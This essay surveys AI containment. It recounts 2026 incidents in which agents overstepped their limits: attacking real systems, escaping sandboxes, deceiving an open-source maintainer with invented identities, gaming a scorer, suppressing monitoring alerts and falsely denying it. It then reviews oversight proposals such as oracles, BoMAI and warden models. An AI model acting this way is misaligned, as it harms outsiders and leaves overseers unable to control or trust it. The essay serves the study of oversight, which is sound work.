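In 2026, several organisations found that agents had done things their operators had not allowed. In July, one agent pressed a real person to approve harmful code during a test, something the test's designers had not planned. Some agents broke through a technical barrier, while others used access that someone had left open. Only a few cases involved deception.

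### The maintainer who refused

AISI was measuring how well models can attack computer systems. It carried out 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges, one of them new. A cyber range is a simulated network where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, some against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

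Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts that later agents found and reused. A single Mythos 5 agent also took most of the actions in one sustained effort. For both reasons, these figures are a poor guide to how often a model would behave this way elsewhere.

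Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes AISI's technical report on how that effort began. The agent searched the internet and found an open-source project (software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to), which it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It then proposed a change containing malicious code.

Such a change needs approval from a maintainer, one of the people who look after the project. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. One false identity posed as a reviewer who had checked the code and found nothing wrong. The agent planned to post this review a few minutes after its own defence of the code, so that the review would seem independent. The model was clearly choosing a message for its effect on a person's decision, which no one could establish from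 Lemoine's transcript.

A member of the public had warned that the change contained malware. The agent denied it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. Another target was suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. The agent briefly gained access to that environment but caused no known harm. The target's code sandbox thus protected them from the agent, after AISI's own sandbox hadn't stopped it from reaching strangers.

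AISI's sandbox worked as intended. The agents ran in virtual machines, and none of them broke out or attacked the institute's other systems. The staff had deliberately let them reach any internet address, partly so that they could download tools and partly because a human attacker would have the same access. Willison found this the most surprising part of the affair. Given that access and the disabled safety filters on the models, he was not at all surprised by the attacks on real targets.

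The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On 28 July an automatic alert from AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it happened. It found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". That is a fair description of the maintainer's decision, but the automatic alert also helped end the episode by prompting AISI's staff to investigate.

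### What did the agent think it was doing?

AISI ran the models without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, so the public could not have used them in this form. In a number of runs, staff had also made errors in setting up the task, which led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going outside the intended scope. These errors made the task harder and may have encouraged desperate methods, but they can't be the full explanation, because in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

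The agents had no instruction to leave real people alone. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed one.

AISI can't say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it thought the maintainers were part of a fictional scenario. The code was equally dangerous to the maintainer either way. But if the agent took the maintainers for scripted characters, its false identities were moves in a game, much like the threats and promises an AI player may make under Yudkowsky's rules. The cover-up doesn't settle what the agent believed, since an agent might also hide its tracks from a fictional reviewer.

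Experts disagree about how much the case reveals about the models. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replies that agents from several developers have repeatedly chosen unauthorised routes when they looked useful. Hobbhahn adds that the developers have billions of dollars at stake in preventing this and still haven't managed it.

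Mitchell's argument explains much of what happened at AISI, where staff asked for an attack and left the network open, but it explains less of the choice to deceive strangers, which nobody had asked for.

### Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents, unlike AISI's, broke out of their isolation. During training and testing in May and June 2026, agents in sandboxes with no internet access found flaws in a shared internal service and used the service to leave one another messages and reach the internet. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a warning shot.

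Three outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Together the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them entirely separate from one another.

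The agents were trying to pass the test. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym were ones that no model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents had worked out how to cheat and already had the answer they were supposed to find. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got it, and Wijk and colleagues think the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

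In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compares the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts of agents' actions and found small falsifications by the agents in roughly 7% of them. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, but investigators have to rely on the same transcripts.

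In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. The people who later led the response to the first security incident didn't know how significant this was. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the shared service. Security staff opened an incident the next day. They closed one route the agents had used and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had internet access and a new message board. OpenAI began stopping the runs only on 19 July, when another alert led to an investigation, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the following day.

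About seven weeks passed between the first sighting and that decision. Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, is blunter than OpenAI, writing in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that the team saw the activity in May and did nothing about it. On either account, the warning failed to reach people who understood it and could stop the runs, and no agent had persuaded anyone to ignore it. OpenAI has since changed its rules and now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

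The agents had little contact with people during the break-in, but one proposed sending the owner of a dataset a single polite email to ask for access. It noted that this might be social engineering (tricking people into granting access) and asked the others to consent or object. Another agent told it not to email a real person without explicit consent and objected that this would take social engineering outside the sandbox, which was a strange limit to set in the middle of a break-in.

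The agents were less careful about believing one another. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. A second agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued, although no human had authorised anything. Deadlines are a familiar way to rush people into mistakes, and this one worked on an agent that had just given a good reason to stop.

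Outsiders can check only part of this account. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette in August (*When AI goes rogue*) that the companies' explanations were plausible but hard to verify, and that some security researchers suspect them of advertising how advanced their models are. The investigation that OpenAI allowed removes some of this doubt, because the researchers took no payment and read more than a thousand transcripts. However, OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, and there was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, including one that, according to Axios, had taken part in the attack.

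### Anthropic finds an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and the company stopped all such tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company found a fourth case, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed.

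The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests. None of the models had to break out to reach the internet. The models then behaved differently from one another.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, in four separate runs. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
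- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, concluded that the target was real and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

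No person had to approve any of this, and the models did not try to persuade anyone to help. The library's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations in the July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation. By September the company had revised this view, and it now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task.

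Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript after editing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but usually kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. They also showed individual results from the incident to copies of the model without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. In similar tests, the internal model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop seems less reassuring.

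Anthropic admits that its claims about what Claude believed were too strong, given that they were based on Claude's own statements. The same caution applies to AISI's case, where the agent's written reasoning is again a main source of evidence about its beliefs.

A model acting as a gatekeeper can make this mistake too. Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have caught the incidents. They would have missed Mythos 5's, because its reasoning led them to conclude that the surroundings were simulated and nobody was at risk. Mythos 5 had not addressed the monitors or, as far as anyone knows, tried to mislead them. Chalmers had warned that a system could influence its observers without speaking to them, though he was thinking of human observers and a far more capable system. The company's newer monitors, which watch actions as they happen and can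 block them, reliably caught the behaviour.

Other companies have found similar open connections. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that an outside tester mistakenly connected OpenAI models to the internet, and the models broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company. Meta disclosed a similar case. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had been lumping together different failures, and that these failures shared a lack of monitoring.

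### An agent denies removing a monitor

In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents, doing routine engineering work inside the company, weakened the systems that monitor for misaligned behaviour. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agents in both cases considered whether to keep the safeguards, then treated ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

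Zorz (2026) gives a fuller account of one case in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. A researcher asked an agent to build test tasks from employees' comments on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and told it not to post there while it searched. When the monitor caused a delay, the agent at first decided that the ban on posting didn't cover automatic safety alerts. A helper agent agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then changed its mind and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording problems, but no one received a warning.

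The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages. This was apparently true, but it left out the fact the researcher most needed.

In the other case, a user asked an agent to copy part of an existing system without changing the user's tools. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. The first agent passed a looser version of that rule to a helper, and both read the looser version as permission to remove the monitor. The first agent then reported that the work was finished without mentioning the monitor. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said it hadn't.

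OpenAI calls the denial false but says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet for the agent's behaviour. The agent may have been too determined to finish the job, which the company calls "benign" over-persistence. OpenAI plans to test whether models avoid this kind of monitoring in particular or just don't understand why it matters. Without an explanation, it would be premature to call the denial a deliberate lie.

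These cases don't fit Mitchell's explanation well, because nobody had asked the agents to hack anything. They are also much closer to everyday use than AISI's test. The developer whose agent describes a weakened check on customers' orders as a tidy-up would be in nearly the same position as this user, who was suspicious enough to ask the right question and still got a wrong answer. Reading the changed code would have been more reliable than asking the agent that changed it.

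No automatic control stopped either run, and OpenAI didn't give either case its highest severity rating, the only one that alerts its security team immediately. Zorz adds that OpenAI has seen several other cases in which an agent started new work with the monitoring turned off. The company has since instructed the model that reviews its agents' actions to look specifically for attempts to disable monitoring.

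| Case | Which boundary failed? | Were people targeted? | Gatekeepers or outsiders? | Who or what stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | None broke; staff had allowed internet access | Yes, with false identities and emails | Outsiders | A maintainer refused the code; AISI's staff ended the runs after an automatic alert |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July | Technical isolation | No; one agent proposed an email and another rejected it | Neither, though the systems attacked belonged to outsiders | OpenAI's staff, after missing an early warning |
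| Anthropic, four incidents | The network, which a misconfiguration had left open | No | Neither, though the systems attacked belonged to outsiders | One model stopped itself; a software library removed a malicious package; Anthropic found the incidents later |
| OpenAI's monitoring cases, October | Monitoring, which the agents weakened | Agents misled their own users, one of them with a false denial | Insiders who were supervising the work | No automatic control; OpenAI discovered the cases afterwards |

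### Were the early writers right about people?

The early writers expected a boxed AI to escape by influencing the people in charge of it. Mythos 5 studied people, invented characters to influence them and considered how its messages would look, without anyone telling it to deceive. The incident partly supports the early argument, even though the model was far short of the superintelligence that the argument assumed.

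Vinge's prisoner, however, wants to be free, whereas Mythos 5 was trying to finish a task that AISI had given it, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of that effort. Anthropic likewise found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. These findings are reassuring about the models' motives, but they also mean that an agent doesn't need a secret plan to deceive somebody, and that a hard task and a person in the way may be enough.

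The maintainer wasn't a gatekeeper in the early writers' sense either, because he or she controlled what went into one software project but had no power over AISI's sandbox. The maintainer also may not have known at first that the contributor was an AI. Bostrom's accomplice is a closer match than Yudkowsky's gatekeeper, although Bostrom assumed that an AI would need only one willing helper, and this agent didn't find any. An outsider isn't trained to deal with the agent but also owes it nothing, and open-source maintainers routinely turn down strangers' code. An overseer who has worked happily with an agent for months might find it harder to refuse, so the maintainer's good judgement isn't strong evidence of how overseers would act.

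The overseers were a weak point, though not because an agent persuaded them to relax its limits. AISI's staff opened the network to get a realistic measurement, which fits the early writers' observation that people might loosen an AI's box to get more use out of it. Anthropic and its partner each misunderstood what the other had set up, and people at OpenAI restarted the evaluations without knowing what their colleagues had seen in May. These two were ordinary failures of communication, which could happen with any dangerous equipment.

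These incidents also didn't test whether a gatekeeper could resist persuasion. An agent that already has internet access has no reason to argue for it. The OpenAI agents that lacked access found a software flaw, which was apparently easier than persuading somebody, and they could have done so even if no employee could be persuaded. Bostrom worried more about how an AI's messages might affect people than about physical containment, but the one clear breakout in these cases was through software. Cotra told Axios that relying only on better-secured test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months.

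The October denial comes closest to the situation the early writers described, because the agent misled the user supervising it about whether it was still being monitored. But the agent had already removed the monitor without giving the user a chance to refuse, rather than persuading the user to give it up.

Known cases probably also overstate how vigilant people are, because a maintainer who is fooled by malicious code may never find out and report it. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident, even though the model hadn't tried to hide anything.

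## Can the human channel be made safe?

The oldest proposals for protecting overseers limit what an AI may say to them, which gives it fewer chances to deceive them. Others try to remove the AI's reason for influencing people, or use a program to check its output. The most practical measures change how people make decisions about the AI.

### Fewer words

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analyse the oracle, an AI that only answers questions. They conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Much of the danger comes from its answers, since people ask questions in order to act on the answers.

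*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a stricter design called a low-bandwidth oracle. The overseers write a list of allowed answers, make sure none could lead to the AI's escape, and let the oracle choose only from the list. In the extreme case, it can answer only yes or no. For more general answers, the overseers might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. That length would be hard to estimate, because a single word such as "fire" can empty a building.

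Bits offer a way to compare such limits, as they did for the bill in Lampson's problem. One multiple-choice question with four options carries $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Ten of them carry 20 bits, which allows about a million different sets of answers:

$4^{10} = 2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$

An agent's explanation of a bug fix might be 500 words long, or about 3,000 characters with spaces. English carries roughly one bit per character, because readers can predict much of each word from what comes before it. The explanation carries about 3,000 bits, 150 times as many as the ten answers. There are around $10^{903}$ messages of that size.

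With only 20 bits, an AI can't tell a story or reply to an objection, and the overseer reads only sentences that overseers wrote. In the persuasion experiments, an AI limited to human speed and length only tied with coached debaters, so a much tighter limit should weaken persuasion further. The AI could try to hide a message in its choice of answers, but 20 bits are barely enough to spell four letters, and someone would have to be looking for them. However, an overseer who gave the AI one such questionnaire a day would receive as many bits in five months as the 500 words contain.

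Fewer bits don't limit the harm that one wrong answer can do. Suppose a government asks an oracle which of two vaccines to give to everyone, and one of them has a fatal defect that nobody has noticed. The answer is a single bit, and it could kill many people. If the overseers will act on whatever answer they receive, the worst outcome is

$\max_{a \in L} H(a)$

where $L$ is the list of allowed answers and $H(a)$ is the harm from acting on answer $a$. The length of the list isn't in the formula. An AI that picks one of a million shades of paint uses about 20 bits and can do almost no harm. Shortening a list makes people safer only if it removes the dangerous answers, and the overseers have to recognise those themselves.

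Yampolskiy dealt with this problem in *Leakproofing the singularity* by restricting the questions as well. A safe question is one that a person could answer without the AI, given enough time. In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each taking three years to develop and test, and no reason to prefer either. The AI says which to try first. If exactly one cure works, a good answer leads to it in three years and a bad answer in six, while a coin toss takes four and a half years on average. Compared with the coin toss, a lying AI therefore delays the cure by a year and a half, and an honest one saves the same amount of time.

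The scientist's own tests keep the harm small in this example. The question would be less safe if one cure passed every test and then made patients ill ten years later. Yampolskiy suggests that a group of experts review each question beforehand, but they would have to notice such possibilities. His rule also excludes questions people can't answer themselves, which are the ones where a superintelligence would help them most.

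Limits don't have to stay this strict for a whole project. According to Babcock and colleagues, Yampolskiy also classified levels of communication by how much information they let through. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a multi-level scheme in which overseers start with tight restrictions on input and output, then relax them step by step to the level they want. But each step means trusting the AI more, based partly on its behaviour at the previous level. An AI trying to get out would behave well there, as Bostrom pointed out about probation periods. Overseers also always have a reason to relax the limits further, because each step gets them more useful answers.

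### What would researchers put up with?

Babcock and colleagues expected researchers to avoid or work around containment that got in their way, so their guidelines describe three grades of it.

- **Heavy containment** is for a superintelligence. The AI might answer only a few yes-or-no questions, and the system would shuffle the answers so that the AI couldn't arrange them into a message. Another option is to run the AI as an encrypted computation, in which the data stays encrypted throughout.
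- **Medium containment** is for teams that think they may be close to human-level AI. It may add to their costs, but not by so much that they fall far behind their competitors.
- **Light containment** consists of convenient tools such as firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes, for teams that don't expect to build anything so capable.

On this scale, most commercial agents have light containment, and their users can talk to them freely. Two of the medium measures would affect the human channel. One would stop the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, which would rule out an office assistant that remembers its user's habits. The other is independent live supervision, which the lab tests with varied drills. AISI had no such monitoring when its agents began to contact strangers.

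The guidelines also suggest keeping books on psychology and salesmanship and personal details about the researchers away from the AI. Babcock and colleagues concede that this conflicts with another aim of safety research, which is to teach AI what people value. To learn that, an AI needs to know a lot about people, and the same knowledge would help it manipulate them.

In a laboratory, only a few people need to deal with the AI directly, so the lab can screen and train them carefully. They may still face extremely clever trickery, and one of them might release the AI deliberately for ideological reasons. Other staff are a risk because they may not know which actions are risky. Plugging in a cable can look harmless, and an AI might send a technician a message by varying its computation to shape a graph of power use. Companies can't screen the users of a commercial coding agent this way, and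 those users read its messages all day.

A tripwire's alert can itself pass the AI's words on to staff. The guidelines mention that tripwires might need to censor the details of what set them off, presumably to prevent this. But staff who can't see the details will find it harder to tell a real alarm from a false one, and Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may disable tripwires that seem to go off for no reason.

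Like the guidelines, Turchin (2021) recommends several layers of defence. It bases this approach on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants and treats confinement as only an additional safety measure. The comparison with power plants is weaker for the human channel, because a reactor can't give its operators reasons to turn off several safety systems at once.

### Shutting the operator in with the AI

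Limits on output guard against an AI that may want to influence the outside world. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) propose a design that would have no reason to do so. Their boxed myopic AI, BoMAI, is a reinforcement learner, so it chooses actions to earn as much reward as possible. It is myopic because it counts only reward from the current episode, a session with a fixed maximum number of steps.

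The computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and gives it a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step earns 0. In an episode of 100 steps, an AI that persuaded the operator to leave after step 60 would lose all the reward it could have earned in the last 40.

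BoMAI could still persuade the operator to do something outside the room later. But the operator can't do it until the door opens, and by then the AI has received all the reward it cares about. Taking over the world would earn it nothing, so it has no reason to try, even if it knows exactly how to do it.

One loophole remains, because BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work. The operator enters each reward on the keyboard, and the computer stores it in memory. If nobody has tampered with the memory, BoMAI's experience fits two theories equally well. Either the reward is what the operator enters, or it is whatever the memory eventually contains. If BoMAI acted on the second theory, it might trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changed the memory.

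Cohen and colleagues try to close this loophole by making BoMAI favour theories that need less memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that needs $\ell$ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. If $\beta = 0.5$ and the dangerous theory needs 20 more cells than the safe one, this factor makes its starting weight about a million times smaller. They prove, under several assumptions, that the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless theories approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0.

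| Assumption | Where it may fail |
|---|---|
| No information leaves the room during an episode | An unknown covert channel would let the AI affect the world before its rewards end |
| The AI's theories include a true description of the world | The AI would have to consider simulations of the entire world, which makes the design impractical |
| Accurate theories in which the outside world affects the rewards need more memory | A dangerous theory might turn out to be the more compact one, and the penalty would then favour it |
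| The AI has had enough experience | The guarantee is about what happens eventually, so it doesn't cover the early episodes |
| The AI maximises the current episode's reward and nothing else | A trained language model may have picked up other aims |

A little evidence supports the memory assumption. Among the better-performing programs on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. For the early episodes, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knew enough about the outside to make elaborate plans. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still calls the design impractical and its claims about the early episodes informal.

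The sealed room doesn't protect the operator. BoMAI earns its reward by convincing the operator, so a correct answer earns more than a wrong one only if the operator can tell them apart. Cohen and colleagues accept this but don't consider deception dangerous here, because people could discover a faulty answer and try again. In a later episode, for example, they could ask for the best argument against a new proposal, and they could become better judges over time. This is reasonable when a mistake shows up early and does little damage, but not for the vaccine with the hidden defect. The deaths wouldn't affect BoMAI's reward, so it would recommend that vaccine if the operator found the case for it more convincing.

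BoMAI might also threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. The operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving, since the AI can reach the world only through the operator. This assumes the operator knows which actions would carry out the threat.

The design would also remove much of what makes an agent useful. A developer who wanted the agent to fix the checkout page would have to sit in a locked room with a copy of the project, and neither the developer nor the agent could download a library or consult a colleague. The developer would also have to score the fix before any customer had tried it.

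### Could a program judge the output?

Yampolskiy wanted simple programs to handle all supervision of the AI and all contact with it. These programs would have no power to release the AI, and flattery or promises to cure diseases wouldn't work on them. Such a program can easily check that an oracle's answer is on the allowed list. Judging whether a longer answer would do harm is much harder, and a result from the theory of computing limits how well any program can do it.

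The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses Turing's result to show that a perfect test for harm is also impossible.

1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect checker. For any program and input, it finishes in a finite time and reports correctly whether running them would harm people.
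2. Take any program $T$ and input $I$. Write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation, and then, if $T$ stops, does something that certainly harms people.
3. The new program does harm if $T$ stops, and otherwise it never gets as far as the harmful part.
4. Give the new program to the checker, without running it. The checker's answer reveals whether $T$ stops.
5. This works for every $T$ and $I$, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so the perfect checker doesn't exist.

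The proof rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but not one that rejects whatever it can't confidently approve. Such a checker will reject some harmless programs, a drawback people already accept in sandboxes. A system-call filter, for example, blocks a risky call without first establishing that it would do damage.

The proof also matters less when the programs are limited. If the rules stop every program after a million steps, a checker can find out whether one finishes in time by running it for a million steps. No real computer has the unlimited memory that Turing's proof assumes. A machine with $n$ bits of memory has only $2^n$ possible states, so a program running on it without outside input must either stop or start repeating itself within $2^n$ steps. This helps more in theory than in practice, because for a single kilobyte of memory, $2^n$ has nearly 2,500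 digits.

Engineers already prove useful facts about restricted programs, including ones that schedule trains. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* gives the example of a fixed tic-tac-toe program, which people can verify completely. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that this approach can't contain a superintelligence, which could run any program and would take the state of the world as input. That is a strong objection to verifying the AI itself, but overseers can often verify a particular piece of its work. An agent could submit its change to the checkout page with a formal proof that customers can see only their own orders, and a small, fixed program could check the proof without any information about the agent.

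Somebody would first have to state precisely what the proof should establish. If nobody thought to specify who can see the orders, the agent could correctly prove that the page accepts valid addresses and still expose the orders. Explanations are harder to check, because whether one misleads a developer depends on what that developer already knows and does next. A language model can try to judge this, but the agent might mislead it too, as Mythos 5's reasoning misled some of Anthropic's monitors.

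### Changing who decides, and when

Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had yet explored countermeasures to the tactics used in the AI-box games. But organisations have long experience protecting decisions from human fraudsters, and several of their methods apply to agents.

| Measure | Cost | Influence it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One person works with the agent and another grants access | The person granting access knows less about the work | The first person may argue the agent's case in good faith |
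| Two people must approve | More labour, and each may rely on the other to be careful | One false explanation can mislead both |
| The team fixes the rules before the run | The rules block needs that nobody foresaw | The agent can describe a request so that it seems to fit the rules |
| Every request waits for a set time | Work stops, even in an emergency | Trust or attachment that builds up over months |
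| A second model warns the user | False alarms lead people to refuse good requests | Manipulation that the model misses, and honest mistakes |

Separation works best if the person granting access never reads the agent's prose. Suppose the agent can only fill in a form with 500 known addresses, a choice of reading or writing, and four lengths of time. That allows $500 \times 2 \times 4 = 4{,}000$ requests, or about 12 bits. A security officer could decide before the run which of them would be dangerous. But the developer could still phone the officer and explain why the agent needs an exception. The developer can also merge code without the officer's help, so separation protects much less against bad advice from the agent than against a request for release.

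How much a second approver helps depends on how often the two make the same mistake. Suppose each would approve 10% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 1%. If their decisions have a correlation of $\rho$, the figure is

$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$

With $p = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, both approve 5.5% of harmful requests, just over half the rate for one person. A team can lower the correlation by having the second person read the changed code before seeing the agent's description of it. This takes longer than reading a summary, so it makes most sense for the few changes that could do serious damage.

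With fixed rules, nobody has to weigh an agent's argument while the agent is making it. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts is an example. A rule also needs to name someone other than the agent to decide unclear cases. In OpenAI's monitoring cases, the agents themselves decided that their instructions allowed them to weaken a safeguard. Somebody must be able to change the rules between runs, and that person becomes a gatekeeper too.

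A delay helps mainly by giving people time to check the agent's claims or talk to a colleague while the agent is silent. It also makes false deadlines useless, such as the six-minute one in the Hugging Face attack. Waiting may do less to weaken the persuasion itself. Most of the AI's effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments faded, but over months. If it faded at a steady rate, it halved roughly every two to four months, so waiting a day would remove only about 1% of it. It may have faded faster at first, but nobody measured that. The AI-box games provide no evidence about delays, because their rules let the AI player skip them.

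### A model that warns the user

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested the last of these measures on people. Some participants had a warden, a second model that reads the conversation and sends the user private warnings. The warden can't see the first model's hidden reasoning or block its messages, so the user still makes the decision.

The preregistered study had 120 participants. Each made four decisions with an AI's help: which of two candidates to hire, which fund to invest in, which plan to present to a board, and how much file access to give a coding agent. In two of the decisions, chosen at random, the AI was an adversary with a hidden goal, and in the other two it was honest. The participant and the AI exchanged about nine to eleven messages. The adversary was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was an older and weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

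The adversary got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Some participants would probably have made the adversary's choice anyway, so the first figure overstates how many it manipulated, but the difference still shows that the warden helped. The warden reduced the adversary's success rate by 45 percentage points in the investment decision, 39 in the file access decision and 38 in the board plan decision. The 19-point reduction in the hiring decision could be due to chance.

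The file-access scenario resembles the access decisions that the persuasion trials left out. The participant wanted a simple website, and the adversary tried to get permission to read and change everything in the participant's home folder. In one conversation, the warden pointed out that a website project didn't need such broad access. A user can check that claim, which may be partly why the warnings worked. However, this was a game for paid volunteers, and nobody's job or real files depended on it.

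The warden also made people more suspicious of honest help. When the AI had no hidden goal, participants with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring scenario, the warden too often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user. False alarms about file access did less damage, because people usually offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading the one file the agent needed.

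False alarms matter more when manipulation is rare. If one request in a thousand were manipulative and the warden had the same effects as in the study, then out of 100,000 requests it would prevent about 35 bad decisions and spoil about 8,600 good ones, or roughly 245 good decisions spoiled for each bad one prevented. That could be worthwhile if a spoiled decision means a short delay and a bad one means a stolen customer database. If both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, the warden would do more good than harm only when at least a fifth of the requests were manipulative.

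Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations, with language models in place of the users, across 14 scenarios, including one in which a sandboxed AI tries to persuade its safety operator to give it unrestricted internet access. Across all the scenarios, adversaries reached their goal 34.7% of the time without a warden and 12.3% with one. Even a warden no more capable than the model it was protecting cut the rate to 13.5%, while one as capable as the adversary cut it to 10.8%. This is encouraging for people who will have to oversee models stronger than the ones they trust. But the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so the percentages are a poor guide to how people would behave.

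In another simulation, warnings that explained the problem worked much better than a fixed notice of risk. An explanation gives the user something to check, but it also adds another source of persuasion to the human channel. If the warden were misaligned, or shared the agent's blind spots, its advice could make matters worse.

The adversary's general instructions didn't mention the warden, so the study provides little evidence about an agent that writes for both the warden and the human. An agent that knew about the warden might avoid pressure and flattery and rely on a calm, plausible falsehood. It might also ask again. If each attempt had the study's 30.4% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be $1 - 0.696^3$, or about 66%, which is as high as for a single attempt without a warden. People would probably become more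 suspicious after the first refusal, so the true figure may be lower. An organisation could limit how often an agent may repeat a request, but this would sometimes block an honest agent that had explained itself badly the first time.

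## When does a sandbox justify giving an agent more freedom?

Wardens, second approvers and delays all slow an agent down, so companies also look for actions that need no approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox where the user sets boundaries in advance, and the agent works freely inside them and asks only when it needs something beyond them. In its later account of its products, Anthropic separates how likely a failure is from how much damage it could do. A tight boundary limits the damage, so people can relax their oversight.

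A rough calculation shows why this makes sense. On average, the damage that one approval prompt prevents is

$q \times c \times H$

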